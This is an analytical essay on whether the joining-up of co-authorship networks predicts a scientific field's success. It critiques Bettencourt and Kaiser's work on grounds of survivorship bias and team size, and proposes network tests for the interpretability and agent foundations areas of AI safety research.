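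*A Century of Science* (2017) suggests that k, the number of papers per scientist, has changed little, at least per year. Scientists averaged about two papers a year throughout the twentieth century, but the number of people they worked with over a career rose from 10 to more than 60. Larger teams probably explain much of this increase, though collaborations with hundreds or thousands of members may have raised the average considerably.

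The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for prion research, one of the fields that Bettencourt and Kaiser studied. The field grew from about 60 authors at its transition to 14,620 in 2005. With a densification exponent of 1.12, its links per author would have risen 1.9-fold. If it had 60 authors by the late 1970s and its teams grew like those in PubMed as a whole, co-authors per paper rose from 1.48 to 3.11, or 2.1-fold. Larger teams could therefore account for all the densification in prion research.

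Larger teams probably can't explain the whole rise in links per author in cosmic inflation, which was about 3.6-fold from the early 1980s to 2005. Team growth at PubMed's rate would give a factor of 1.7, and a change from two authors per paper to three would give a factor of 2. Either way, a factor of about 2 is left unexplained, and it could come from authors writing more papers or working with more varied partners. In quantum computing, links per author rose about 2.2-fold. If that field reached its transition in the early 1990s, PubMed's growth over the same period gives a factor of only 1.3.

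These estimates tend to exaggerate the effect of larger teams, because the networks keep links from the early years, when teams were small. Uneven team sizes have the opposite effect, because a few papers with very many authors add many links. Bettencourt and Kaiser could replace the estimates with measurements by calculating the average degree each field would have had if the number of authors per paper had stayed at its early level.

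Other networks also densify for reasons besides larger groups. *Evolution of Real-world Hypergraphs* (2020) counts each group once, regardless of size, and still finds that the number of groups grew faster than the number of members in six datasets. *Graph Evolution* reports densification in networks from several domains, so scientific concepts aren't necessarily the cause of the densification in co-authorship networks that team size can't explain.

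Average team sizes have risen gradually for decades, so they also can't easily explain a sudden change like the one in quantum computing in the mid-1990s. Unless teams in that field suddenly got larger, its researchers must have started writing more papers or working with new people.

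## Evidence on whether the transition predicts a field's future

The transition to a connected co-authorship network could still help predict a field's future even if larger teams or ordinary working habits cause it. To help a funder, it would have to happen while support can still make a difference, and it would have to be better than a count of authors at distinguishing topics that will last from topics that will fade.

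Bettencourt and Kaiser were cautious about forecasting in 2008, when they thought finding the first papers in a field was "probably impossible". By 2015, they were hoping for a predictive theory that could guide science policy. In a mailing-list post, *Paper on scientometrics*, Wojick (2013) wrote that the pattern his team at OSTI had identified appeared to be universal. He left out the 2008 caveat that a giant component is probably necessary for a breakthrough but not sufficient.

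### What a necessary condition can tell a funder

Even if every successful field eventually forms a giant component, a funder shouldn't reject topics just because they lack one, since every successful field that began as separate groups also lacked one at first. By Bettencourt and Kaiser's count, quantum computing formed one when it had 171 authors, so a funder who required one would have turned the field down when it had 100.

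Even if every successful field must go through the transition, a topic that hasn't done so can be ruled out only if successful fields have always gone through it by a certain size. The co-authorship networks of the nine fields in the 2015 paper joined up at sizes ranging from 18 to 6,285 authors, which is too wide a range to give a usable cutoff.

Judging by the same figures, the transition seems to come early. The median field passed it with 3.3 percent of the authors it had by the end of the data, and the slowest, sustainability science, with 17 percent. But if a field later grows very large, any event early in its history will have happened when it had a small share of its final authors. A topic that passed the transition at 200 authors and stopped growing at 250 would have done so with 80 percent of its final authors, and the sample contains no such topic.

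The transition also takes time to recognise, because susceptibility has to fall for a while before anyone can tell that it has peaked. In a small field, it may rise again when two medium-sized groups merge.

### Giant components without a field

Bettencourt and Kaiser's two examples of a transition without a single field, US patents and arXiv, come from 2005 work by Jure Leskovec, Jon Kleinberg and Christos Faloutsos. *Graph Evolution*, the longer version of that work, shows that the examples are less direct than they sound. The patent network links 3.9 million patents by citation, so it doesn't show whether the inventors worked together. The arXiv author networks each cover one of five subject categories and range from 5,855 to 19,393 authors.

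The categories are still much broader than a field. The condensed matter network had a giant component, but Citron and Way later found none in 11 of the 50 topics they identified in that category. These networks also start almost empty in 1992, soon after the archive opened. Many of the physicists had already worked together for years, so the giant component probably grew because they started posting their papers online, not because they were forming a community.

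Film actors provide a clearer example of a giant component forming without a scientific concept to unite it. In a network of 896,192 actors and the films they appeared in, the largest component held less than 15 percent of the nodes before 1910, when a giant component began to form. Film-making was becoming an industry at about that time, so the giant component may have marked the industry's beginning.

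Whether a giant component counts as a false alarm depends on what the funder wants to predict. The one in cosmic string research correctly indicated that a community had formed, but it would have misled a funder who used it to predict which theory of the early universe would win. *Visual Conceptualizations and Models of Science* (2009), an editorial that introduced the 2009 article by Bettencourt and colleagues, notes that topological transitions can accompany periods of settlement as well as new discoveries. A funder who wants to back a topic before its main results are in would treat those two cases very differently.

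### Established fields that the sign would miss

In subjects where people mostly write alone, a field can last for generations without a giant component. Suppose that 90 percent of a subject's papers have one author, the rest have two, and every author writes six papers. The team factor is 0.18 and the paper factor is 5. Their product is 0.91, which is below 1, so random mixing would not produce a giant component, even if the authors read one another's work closely.

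Social work research comes fairly close to being a field that succeeded without a giant component. It has long had its own journals and university departments, but only about 20 percent of its authors were in the largest component. Bettencourt and Kaiser describe the transition as the growth of the largest component from a small fraction of the network to a majority, so social work had not made it by their standard. If social work nevertheless counts as a successful field, a giant component is not necessary for success.

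A field can also have a giant component without going through the transition. Peridynamics, for example, grew outwards from one founder, so anyone looking for a merger of separate groups would have missed the field.

### Choosing fields because they succeeded

All nine fields in the 2015 paper made the transition and grew into recognised areas of research. Bettencourt and Kaiser's only example of a failed field is cold fusion, which did not make the transition and appears only in the earlier study.

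Even if these ten cases were a random sample, they would be too few to show whether forming a giant component predicts a field's success. If only 72 percent of successful fields formed one, all nine fields in a random sample of successes would still have done so about one time in twenty. A single failed topic would lack one equally often if 95 percent of failed topics formed one. The evidence is therefore compatible with giant components being almost as common among failures as among successes, or even more common.

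Topics that faded may also look more fragmented in hindsight than they were. Researchers in a successful field settle on a vocabulary, which others can later use to find the field's papers. Those working on a topic that fades may never agree on terms, so a search is likely to miss more of their papers, and the missing papers break the network into pieces.

A sign can be present in nearly every surviving field and still predict little, as the following invented figures show. Suppose a funder follows 200 new topics for ten years.

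| | Still active | Faded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formed a giant component early | 19 | 153 | 172 |
| Did not | 1 | 27 | 28 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Only 11 percent of the topics that formed a giant component early survived, compared with 10 percent of the whole list. A historian who studied only the 20 survivors would miss this, because 95 percent of them had formed one early. The absence of a giant component is somewhat more useful for prediction, because only 4 percent of the topics without one survived.

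If only 54 of the topics that faded had formed a giant component, rather than 153, the survival rate among topics with one would be 26 percent. How well a giant component predicts survival therefore depends mainly on how many failed topics also formed one, which a study of survivors can't measure.

Topic size also complicates the comparison. Large topics are more likely to have a giant component and probably also more likely to last. A giant component could therefore appear to predict survival even if a funder could learn nothing more from it than from the number of authors.

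### A forecast from counts of papers

A rule that uses no collaboration data gives some idea of what the transition would have to beat. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, studied 80,814 papers from five AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Their rule flags a topic that meets all of these conditions:

- It first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
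- Its count grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two yearly intervals.
- It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers that year.

They applied the rule to 223 topics as of 2022 and checked which ones had at least tripled their yearly number of papers by 2025. Thirty had, or 13.5 percent. The rule had flagged 71 topics, and 19 of these tripled, which is 27 percent of the flagged topics and 63 percent of all the topics that tripled. A random selection of 71 topics would have included about 10 that tripled.

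This is better than chance, but the test was easier than it looks. Khanbayov and Kurban set their thresholds using data up to 2021, but they drew the conditions themselves from cases that include large language models and a graphics technique called 3D Gaussian splatting, both of which surged later. Some topics also overlap, since their ranking lists "large language model" and "large language models" separately, so there were fewer than 223 independent tests.

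Tripling is also a weak measure of success. The five conferences together published 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so a topic could get most of the way to tripling just by keeping its share. Federated learning, which trains a model on data held in many places, counts as a false alarm although it grew 2.5-fold. Interpretability grew 4.4-fold, but the rule did not flag it because it was no longer new. A surge also may not last. Papers on neural radiance fields, another graphics technique, peaked at one of the conferences in 2023 and then declined.

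Khanbayov and Kurban recommend the rule only for screening and call for a test on future data. They have published 126 candidates based on the 2025 papers. If the rule remains as accurate, about 34 of these will triple.

Some recent studies use collaboration data but don't test whether the transition predicts a field's future. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) builds a network of authors and keywords, scores research areas on three criteria, and calls the top 1 percent emerging, so the share of emerging areas is always the same, whether or not they last. *Multilayer network science* (2025) reports that prediction improves when researchers combine the collaboration network with citations and keyword similarity.

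*Beyond coauthorship* tested whether similarity of work predicted which authors would later write together better than simpler measures, such as authors' popularity. A forecast based on giant components should likewise have to predict a field's future better than author counts do.

### New terms, citations and methods

Bursts of new terms can appear before researchers have had time to collaborate, but hype can also cause them. Khanbayov and Kurban reduce the effect of hype by counting only papers that conferences accepted, though reviewers can also favor fashionable topics.

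Citation patterns are closer to what the transition is supposed to detect, since they show which ideas people use together. Nakajima and colleagues linked papers that appeared in the same reference lists and measured how strongly the papers divided into separate clusters. In superstring theory, the division weakened most clearly in the three years ending in 1985, which fits Green and Schwarz's result of 1984. Because it is uncertain when the co-authorship network joined up, the citation data are better evidence than the co-authorship data that ideas came together at that time.

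However, a single paper can produce much of the effect. When Nakajima and colleagues excluded one review article from higher-order network science, which studies interactions among three or more things at once, only about 20 percent of the decline remained. When they excluded the most influential paper in each of two other fields, about half remained in superstring theory and 80 percent in graph representation learning, a branch of machine learning. A review cites work from many areas whether or not researchers in those areas have begun to use one another's results.

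The measure also fell sharply at other times, such as 1992 in superstring theory and 2014 in graph representation learning. Nakajima and colleagues interpret these declines as early signs or later reorganisations, but an observer at the time would not have known which. They also chose three areas that had already emerged or changed, so their study can't show how often the measure falls in topics that fail to develop.

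Chen, Chen and colleagues (2009), in *Towards an Explanatory and Computational Theory of Scientific Discovery*, propose that major discoveries connect separate bodies of knowledge. Their three cases, two Nobel Prize-winning discoveries and one in string theory, were all successes. They also describe a real example of the problem illustrated by the invented table. Eugene Garfield, who studied citations, found eight Nobel laureates among the 100 most cited authors of 1981 to 1990. Laureates commonly had high citation counts, but so did many other scientists, so the counts predicted prizes poorly.

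A new method is another possible sign that a field is forming. *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (Krauss, 2025) traced the origins of more than 350 major fields and found that each depended on a new method or tool. About a quarter of the fields, including laser physics and econometrics, are the study of a method. This sign could appear earlier than a giant component, because a method has to exist before people can use it together. The two accounts are compatible, since Bettencourt and Kaiser expect shared methods to be one of the things that unite separate groups.

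But Krauss also started from fields that exist, and most new methods don't create one. In a sample of more than 3 million articles, Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026) found that the share of papers mainly contributing a new method doubled between 1980 and 2019. If only one article in a hundred mainly contributed a new method, the sample would contain more than 30,000 such articles, compared with some 350 major fields in the history of science. Krauss's claim concerns powerful methods, which would narrow the list, but a funder would have to recognise which methods were powerful before the field existed.

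### The critical mass of a research group

Some studies of critical mass in science concern the size of research groups, not fields. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, argue that a group's quality depends more on interactions between its members than on their average ability. A group of 4 people has 6 pairs, or 1.5 per person, and a group of 8 has 28, or 3.5 per person. If each pair adds to the group's work, quality per person rises linearly as the group grows.

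*The extensive nature of group quality* (2010) explains why this doesn't continue indefinitely. Above a certain size, called the upper critical mass, interaction between all pairs of members no longer drives quality, so quality per head rises more slowly. *Statistics of statisticians* (2011), which applies this theory to UK groups, says that groups must also reach a lower critical mass to be viable in the long term. The policy advice is to support groups between the two sizes ahead of larger ones.

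The theory measures quality using the UK's Research Assessment Exercise. *Academic research groups* (2015), a later paper on the theory, acknowledges that several analyses based on citations found no critical mass. It also considers the possibility that good groups attract more people, so that quality determines size.

Even if the theory is right, it doesn't predict how many people a field needs. A strong group of 30 may be the only one in the world working on its topic. A hundred groups of two, all below the lower critical mass, may form a giant component if their members often co-author papers with people elsewhere.

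### A test that starts before the outcome is known

To test whether the transition predicts a field's future, researchers would have to choose topics before knowing how they turn out. An algorithm could select them from the latest papers, so that the list included topics that experts expect to fail. The researchers would publish the list with the search rules, the size at which a component counts as giant, and the date for checking the results.

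Studies of whether the transition predicts a field's future should separately record whether a topic sustains itself and whether its results hold up. Counts of new and departing authors would show the first, and specialists who had not seen the network data could judge the second. The studies should compare topics with similar numbers of authors, team sizes and papers per author, because otherwise a giant component might predict these outcomes only because it reflects one of those differences.

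If 20 percent of connected topics lasted and 10 percent of the others did, the list would need about 200 topics of each kind to show the difference reliably.

Researchers could get a provisional answer sooner by choosing topics using only papers published by 2010 and following those topics to the present. The algorithm would also have to learn its vocabulary from those papers alone. Citron and Way's topics would be unsuitable because their vocabulary came from papers published up to 2015.

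A smaller test could use existing data, since Khanbayov and Kurban have released the topic labels for their papers and the conferences publish the authors' names. Someone could reconstruct the co-authorship network of each of the 223 topics as it stood in 2022, then test whether adding the largest component's share to their rule would have raised its precision above 27 percent without missing more of the topics that tripled. Applying the same calculation to the topics in their 2025 data, including those the rule did not flag, would produce forecasts that anyone could check in 2028.

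## Applying the measure to interpretability and agent foundations

No published study appears to have tested whether the co-authorship network of interpretability or agent foundations has formed a giant component. The closest work covers AI safety as a whole. It gives some idea of how safety researchers collaborate, but a test of either area would have to avoid that work's problems.

### Existing studies of collaboration

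In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) asked how far apart the AI safety and AI ethics research communities are. They describe safety researchers as working on technical guarantees and long-term catastrophic risks, and ethics researchers as working on fairness, accountability and present harms. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then kept those that matched a list of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

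Their author network includes only the 4,564 people with at least two of these papers. They report that 83.1 percent of its links join authors from the same community, and that crossing between communities takes more steps than chance would predict. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the two labels are shuffled at random.

Their main results don't include the largest component's share of authors, but the 21.5 percent gives a rough lower limit. With shuffled labels, that figure is the chance that two random authors are within five steps of each other, which requires them to be in the same component. If the largest component holds a share P of the authors, two random authors both belong to it with probability P². If nearly all the connected pairs are in that component, P must be at least 46 percent. So the combined network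 of regular safety and ethics authors probably has a giant component. That doesn't show that any one area of safety has its own, because the links that hold the network together may come from papers on other subjects.

The 83.1 percent probably overstates the division between the communities. Roytburg and Miller call an author purely safety or purely ethics if all the matching keywords in their papers come from one list. By this rule, a purely safety author and a purely ethics author cannot have written a paper together, because the joint paper would make at least one of them mixed. Every link between the communities must therefore include at least one mixed author. Mixed authors make up 51 percent of the network, and the study presumably assigned each of them to the nearer side. The published percentages support this, because those for safety, for ethics and for the whole network are exactly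 consistent with each other if everyone counted is on one of two sides.

Co-authors are also likely to get the same label whatever their preferences, because each joint paper moves both their scores in the same direction. Shuffling the labels removes this effect from the comparison network, so the comparison can't correct for it. Labelling each pair of authors using only the papers they did not write together would reduce this bias.

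Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the connection between the communities depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But the figure is 52.9 percent with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration comes from the network having a few very well-connected authors, whichever groups are compared. They add that this 1 percent no longer plays a role once they remove the 100 best-connected authors. But 1 percent of 4,564 is 46 people, so the removal included all of them.

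*Researching Alignment Research* (2022) looked at forum posts as well as papers, and found a fast-growing field with several subfields emerging in parallel. Applied work tended to appear on arXiv, and theoretical work on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post and discuss alignment work. Most forum posts had one author or a small team, but the forum added the option to list several authors late, so some early posts may credit one person with joint work.

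### How large the two areas are

Interpretability is many times larger than agent foundations. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on reverse engineering, which tries to recover the algorithms inside a trained model, and another 50 to 100 on sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features. It gives no estimate for agent foundations itself, but puts several neighbouring theoretical agendas at 1 to 10 each. The reviewers say they are specialists in almost none of these areas and spent about two hours on each entry.

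| Count | Interpretability | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Papers at three machine-learning conferences, 2019 to mid-2026 | 657 | 27 |
| Full-time staff at listed safety organisations, 2025 | about 122 | about 8 |
| Works listed by Arb Research for 2025 | 33 on reverse engineering, 44 on sparse coding | 10 |

The conference figures come from running a language model on the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They leave out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

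The staff figures come from an informal list that places each organisation in a single category. For example, all 40 people listed at Anthropic are counted under interpretability, but none of the 30 listed at Google DeepMind are, even though it also has an interpretability team. A member of one listed research centre put its technical staff at about 18, compared with 10 on the list. The list also omits most university researchers who don't describe their work as safety.

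Authors without ties to a known safety organisation or funder may be the majority. Such an organisation or funder backed 5 of the 9 safety papers at these conferences in 2019 and 150 of the 954 in 2026. An investigator who starts from the staff lists of safety organisations would therefore miss most of the current papers.

The list also shows how much agent foundations once depended on one employer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute employed 10 of the 18 agent foundations researchers listed, and it ended that work in 2024. A co-authorship network that keeps old links would not show the loss.

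### A procedure for the test

An investigator could run the test on either area as follows:

1. Choose the papers and posts before drawing any network, using one narrow and one broad definition of the area, and publish both lists.
2. For each year, calculate the largest component's share of authors (P), the susceptibility (S), the average degree and the mean path length in the largest component. Calculate P for all authors and again for those with at least two papers.
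3. Repeat the calculation with links that expire after two and five years, removing inactive authors too.
4. Repeat it without papers that have more than ten authors, and then leaving out one paper at a time.
5. Compare the results with those for random machine-learning papers from the same years with the same team sizes, and for other machine-learning topics with about as many papers.

The definition of interpretability could easily decide the result. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three strands of research. In one, researchers build models simple enough to understand, such as small decision trees. In another, they explain why a model made a particular decision. In the most recent, mechanistic interpretability, they study how a model solves a whole class of problems. People use the term "mechanistic interpretability" inconsistently,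 and a search for it would miss earlier work on the same questions, much as a search for "prion" misses research from before 1982. A search for "interpretability" would combine all three strands, whose authors may have little contact with one another.

Some important papers are also absent from the usual databases. Anthropic's interpretability team publishes on its own website, Transformer Circuits, and influential earlier papers appeared in Distill, an online journal. A database of nearly 4,000 safety papers, assembled by following citations on arXiv, at first contained nothing from Distill and lacked two papers from Transformer Circuits. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and company reports.

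Removing papers with more than ten authors would also discard some real collaboration, since laboratories often list everyone who helped build an experiment. It would help to calculate P a third way, dropping only reviews and position papers, in which people may have contributed opinions without doing research together.

The comparison with random papers controls for team size, but it is too easy to pass because a random selection has few repeat authors, as in the test on physics papers. The comparison with other topics is harder to pass. If interpretability formed a giant component at the same size as most other machine-learning topics, that would show that it is a normal topic in a collaborative discipline.

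### Interpretability and the links it inherits

Interpretability would probably pass a simple test, because many of its authors belong to a discipline that was already well connected. Suppose two computer-vision groups have written together for years and both take up interpretability. Their first joint paper on it joins two components in the interpretability network, although the new subject did not bring the groups together. To detect this, the investigator could take each pair of authors whose work joined two components and look up when they first wrote together on any subject. If most pairs had done so before either author took up interpretability, the network's connections would have come from machine learning.

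Some evidence suggests that machine learning can connect other subjects in this way. *Beyond coauthorship* credits machine-learning papers by several institutions with drawing isolated clusters of transportation researchers into the giant component. The study doesn't test this by removing those papers, though doing so would be simple.

Fellowship programmes also create links. At the three conferences, researchers from Google DeepMind appeared on 107 safety papers but led only 42, partly because laboratory staff often supervise work led by people outside the laboratory. A supervisor who takes fellows from several universities each year connects the fellows' groups much as a travelling postdoc would, even if those groups don't share a method.

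A single paper can also produce most of a transition. Suppose a field has 250 authors, split into one group of 100, one of 80 and seven of 10, so P is 40 percent. If someone in the largest group writes a paper with someone in the second largest, the two groups merge and P rises to 72 percent.

| | Before the joint paper | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Largest component's share (P) | 40% | 72% |
| Susceptibility (S) | 28.4 | 2.8 |
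| Increase in average degree | – | 0.008 |

S falls to a tenth of its earlier value, which would look like the decline after a peak on a chart. But apart from two people, the groups know each other's ideas no better than before. Recalculating P with one paper left out at a time would expose this, because P would drop back to 40 percent without the joint paper. If P stayed above 60 percent whichever paper was left out, the groups would have to be connected in several places.

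*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* could have this effect. It has 29 authors from 19 organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, several universities and small non-profits. It creates 406 links in a co-authorship network. Added to 300 papers with four authors each, it would raise the team factor from 3 to 3.6.

The paper reports no joint experiment. Apollo Research synthesised the authors' views on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, and the paper states that it doesn't necessarily represent any individual author's opinion. A funder's commission was therefore enough to link any of these groups that were still separate in the co-authorship network. The review is still some evidence of a common field, because 29 people from 19 organisations agreed to put their names to one list of unsolved problems, though they could do so without sharing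 a method for solving them.

The review may also have done little to join separate groups, because some of its authors were close to one another through ordinary research. Five works in Arb Research's list for 2025 connect Tom McGrath of Goodfire to Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. McGrath wrote with Eric Michaud, Michaud with Max Tegmark, Tegmark with Subhash Kantamneni, Kantamneni with Clément Dumas, and Dumas with Nanda. McGrath, Michaud, Tegmark and Nanda all co-wrote the review, and this chain would connect them without it. Tracing such chains for all 29 authors, including in the years before 2025, could establish whether the review merged components or only shortened paths inside one.

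### Agent foundations and the links it lacks

Agent foundations would probably fail the test even if its researchers share concepts, because many of them work alone. If 60 percent of an area's authors never write with anyone, P cannot exceed 40 percent, however closely the rest collaborate.

If 60 of 100 authors always write alone and the other 40 form a single component, P is 40 percent. If the 40 instead form ten separate groups of four, P is 4 percent. Average degree would mislead here because it can be higher for the separate groups. With every pair in a group linked, the ten groups have 60 links and an average degree of 1.2, while a single component of 40 people needs only 39 links, an average degree of 0.78. It makes sense to calculate P both for everyone and for only the people who have at least one co-author. The second calculation gives 100 percent for the single component and 10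 percent for the ten groups.

Arb Research's list gives a small real example. It includes eight works on agent foundations from 2025 with named authors, and six of the eight have a single author. Cole Wyeth wrote or co-wrote four of them. In the resulting network, Wyeth, Marcus Hutter and Wyeth's other co-authors form one component, while Alex Altair, Sven Neth and John Wentworth are isolated. Adding the list's other theoretical agendas connects Michael Cohen to Hutter and David Lorell to Wentworth, but the two groups remain separate.

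These papers are only a sample of one year's work. A complete network would have more links but would still be very small. In the physics sample, no arXiv topic with fewer than 450 papers became densely connected, and the three machine-learning conferences accepted 27 papers on agent foundations in over seven years. In an area this size, one joint paper or one departure could change P by many percentage points, so a yearly chart would mostly show chance changes.

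Much of the work is also on forums. In a 2022 survey, about half of the respondents said they mainly shared their research on the Alignment Forum. A search of journals and conferences alone could therefore miss enough papers to make a connected area look fragmented.

Including forum posts introduces new errors. Someone has to decide which posts count as research, and a short comment on another person's theorem may matter more than a long essay. Authors also use account names. Arb Research lists the same person as "John Wentworth" in one place and "johnswentworth" in another, and a program would treat these as two people. Lorell is a co-author of both, so they stay in the same component, but the average degree and the number of authors would be wrong.

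Even a complete record of co-authorship would miss some of the ways ideas spread in this area. Arb Research lists a work by Sam Eisenstat that presents condensation, a theory of concepts, and a separate piece on condensation by Abram Demski. Demski apparently took up Eisenstat's idea, which is just the kind of spread Bettencourt and Kaiser would want to detect, but two single-author works add no link to a co-authorship network.

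### Other ways to link researchers

An investigator could link researchers in agent foundations by something other than co-authorship, but each kind of link measures a different relationship.

| Two people are linked if | What the link would measure | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| One commented on the other's post | Attention | Critics count as much as followers |
| One thanked the other in a paper or post | Advice and help | Authors may thank well-known people out of courtesy |
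| Both attended the same workshop | A chance to meet | Everyone present becomes linked at once |
| Both took part in the same programme | Common training | Organisers chose the group, and its members may never work together |

Comments are plentiful and dated, so they would allow a yearly network even for a small area. But a few people comment on nearly everything, and they would join the whole area into one component almost immediately. Linking two people only if each has replied to the other on several posts would better indicate continuing exchange. Even then, two people who have argued for years because they reject each other's assumptions would have a strong link. That may be appropriate for judging whether they belong to one community, but it is weak evidence that they share concepts.

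Acknowledgements come closer to collaboration, because people usually thank those who read a draft or suggested a proof. An investigator should count only thanks to individuals. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the safety papers at the three conferences. Treating a shared funder as a link would put everyone who wrote those papers in a single component, which would show only who paid for the research.

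Workshop attendance has the same weakness on a larger scale. FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports that more than 300 researchers attended a two-day meeting that December. Linking every pair of them would create at least 44,850 links, over a hundred times as many as the 29-author review creates. The talks ranged from interpretability to cybersecurity and governance, so most pairs of attendees had probably not discussed each other's research. Records of who shared a small discussion group would be more useful, if organisers kept them.

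Shared programmes matter more in agent foundations than in larger areas, because a single fellowship can train a noticeable part of the next generation. Altair's retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship is one of the works in Arb Research's list. Programme records would help show whether the area sustains itself, since they list who entered, and an investigator could check who was still publishing some years later. They are weaker evidence of a connected field, because a network that links people by shared programme would show ten fellows as a clique even if they had worked on ten unrelated projects.

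Researchers could test these substitutes for co-authorship on interpretability, which has enough joint papers for comparison. They would map the field's networks of comments, acknowledgements and shared programmes up to, say, 2023, and check which best predicted who wrote together afterwards. If people who thanked each other became co-authors far more often than people who attended the same workshop, acknowledgements would be the better choice for agent foundations. The result might not carry over completely, because people in a theoretical area may exchange ideas for years without any reason to write together.

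A threshold derived from co-authorship networks would not apply to any of these networks. A network of comments, for example, might have a giant component in its first month, so only a comparison with similar online communities would show whether that was unusual.

### What researchers say about their own progress

The test's likely results don't match what people in interpretability say about the field's progress. Sharkey and colleagues write that mechanistic interpretability still has "considerable distance to cover" before it makes satisfactory progress on most of its goals. These goals include monitoring AI systems for dangerous reasoning and predicting how they will behave in new situations. They think current methods for breaking a model into parts have a weak theoretical basis, and say the field needs better methods as well as wider use of existing ones.

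Some researchers have since changed direction. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found negative results on practical tasks for sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse coding, and decided to give them lower priority, according to the title of a report that Arb Research lists among critiques of sparse coding. Even so, Arb Research lists more 2025 works for sparse coding than for reverse engineering. The website version of the review, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), has a separate entry for "pragmatic interpretability", whose supporters use simple tools to solve particular safety problems and don't try to reverse-engineer a model completely.

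A disagreement of this kind can occur inside one component. Sharkey is listed under both reverse engineering and pragmatic interpretability, and co-wrote the 29-author review with Nanda, who is prominent in the pragmatic approach. Researchers who doubt that complete reverse engineering will work can still be only one or two co-authorship links from those attempting it. If the pragmatic approach became its own field, old co-authorships would hide the separation for as long as they stayed in the network. Removing each link after two years would reveal it sooner.

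Published judgements of agent foundations are harder to find. The title of Altair's 2025 essay, *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, suggests that even researchers in the area have not settled what kind of subject it is. Arb Research describes the area's aim as philosophical clarity and mathematical definitions of concepts such as agency and abstraction that "might be useful" for aligning very capable systems. On Bettencourt and Kaiser's account, an area whose researchers are still looking for basic definitions should not have a unified network yet. A low P would fit that account, but it would fit equally well with a mature area whose researchers write alone.

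### Counting researchers when AI systems do part of the work

All these measures assume that people do the research and that a paper's authors did most of the work on it. That is becoming less true in AI safety. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested AI systems that search for ways to correct ten known faults in how models behave. It compared these systems with 28 people, each with at least a year of technical safety experience and a paper on the relevant fault.

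The study covers only faults that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and cautions that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Agent foundations is largely that kind of research. Parts of interpretability have benchmarks, and Sharkey and colleagues already discuss automating some of its steps. If automated research works best where success is easy to measure, interpretability could widen its lead in number of papers without gaining any researchers, and the two areas' output would then be weaker evidence about the researchers in each.

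Fully automated papers are still a small part of the literature. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) dates the first one accepted at a peer-reviewed workshop to 2025. It also reports that the best AI agent scored 38.8 percent on PaperArena, a test of research tasks, compared with 83.5 percent for experts with doctorates. Newer systems may do better. AI help with parts of a project is probably much more common, but author lists don't record it.

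This help could break up a co-authorship network while research speeds up. Suppose that everyone in a field writes two papers, each with three authors. The paper factor is 1 and the team factor is 2, so their product is 2 and random mixing produces a giant component. AI systems then let everyone write six papers, but nine papers in ten have a single author and the rest have two, as in the earlier example of a subject where people mostly write alone. The product falls to 0.91, so the giant component disappears even though the same number of people now produce eight times as many papers.

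AI systems could also create a giant component by making a few researchers more productive, in which case its appearance would be poor evidence that the field's ideas had come together. If everyone writes one paper with two colleagues, the network consists of separate teams of three. If AI systems then let one researcher in ten write six papers, still in teams of three, the product rises from 0 to 4 and a giant component appears.

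An AI system should never be a node in the network. If 40 people who had always worked alone each listed the same system as a co-author, they would form one component in which nobody was more than two steps from anyone else. The same would happen if they all listed the same statistics program as an author.

There is a similar problem with using headcounts to judge whether an area can sustain itself. The reproductive number is based on people recruiting other people, but a laboratory can also add automated researchers by paying for more computing power. An area with eight people and many AI systems might produce as much as one with eighty people, and its output could keep growing after it had stopped training successors. It would then depend on whoever paid for the computing and on the few people able to tell which results were right. To track this dependence, an investigator would need to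 count the researchers who choose the questions and check the answers, and record how many of them are new each year.
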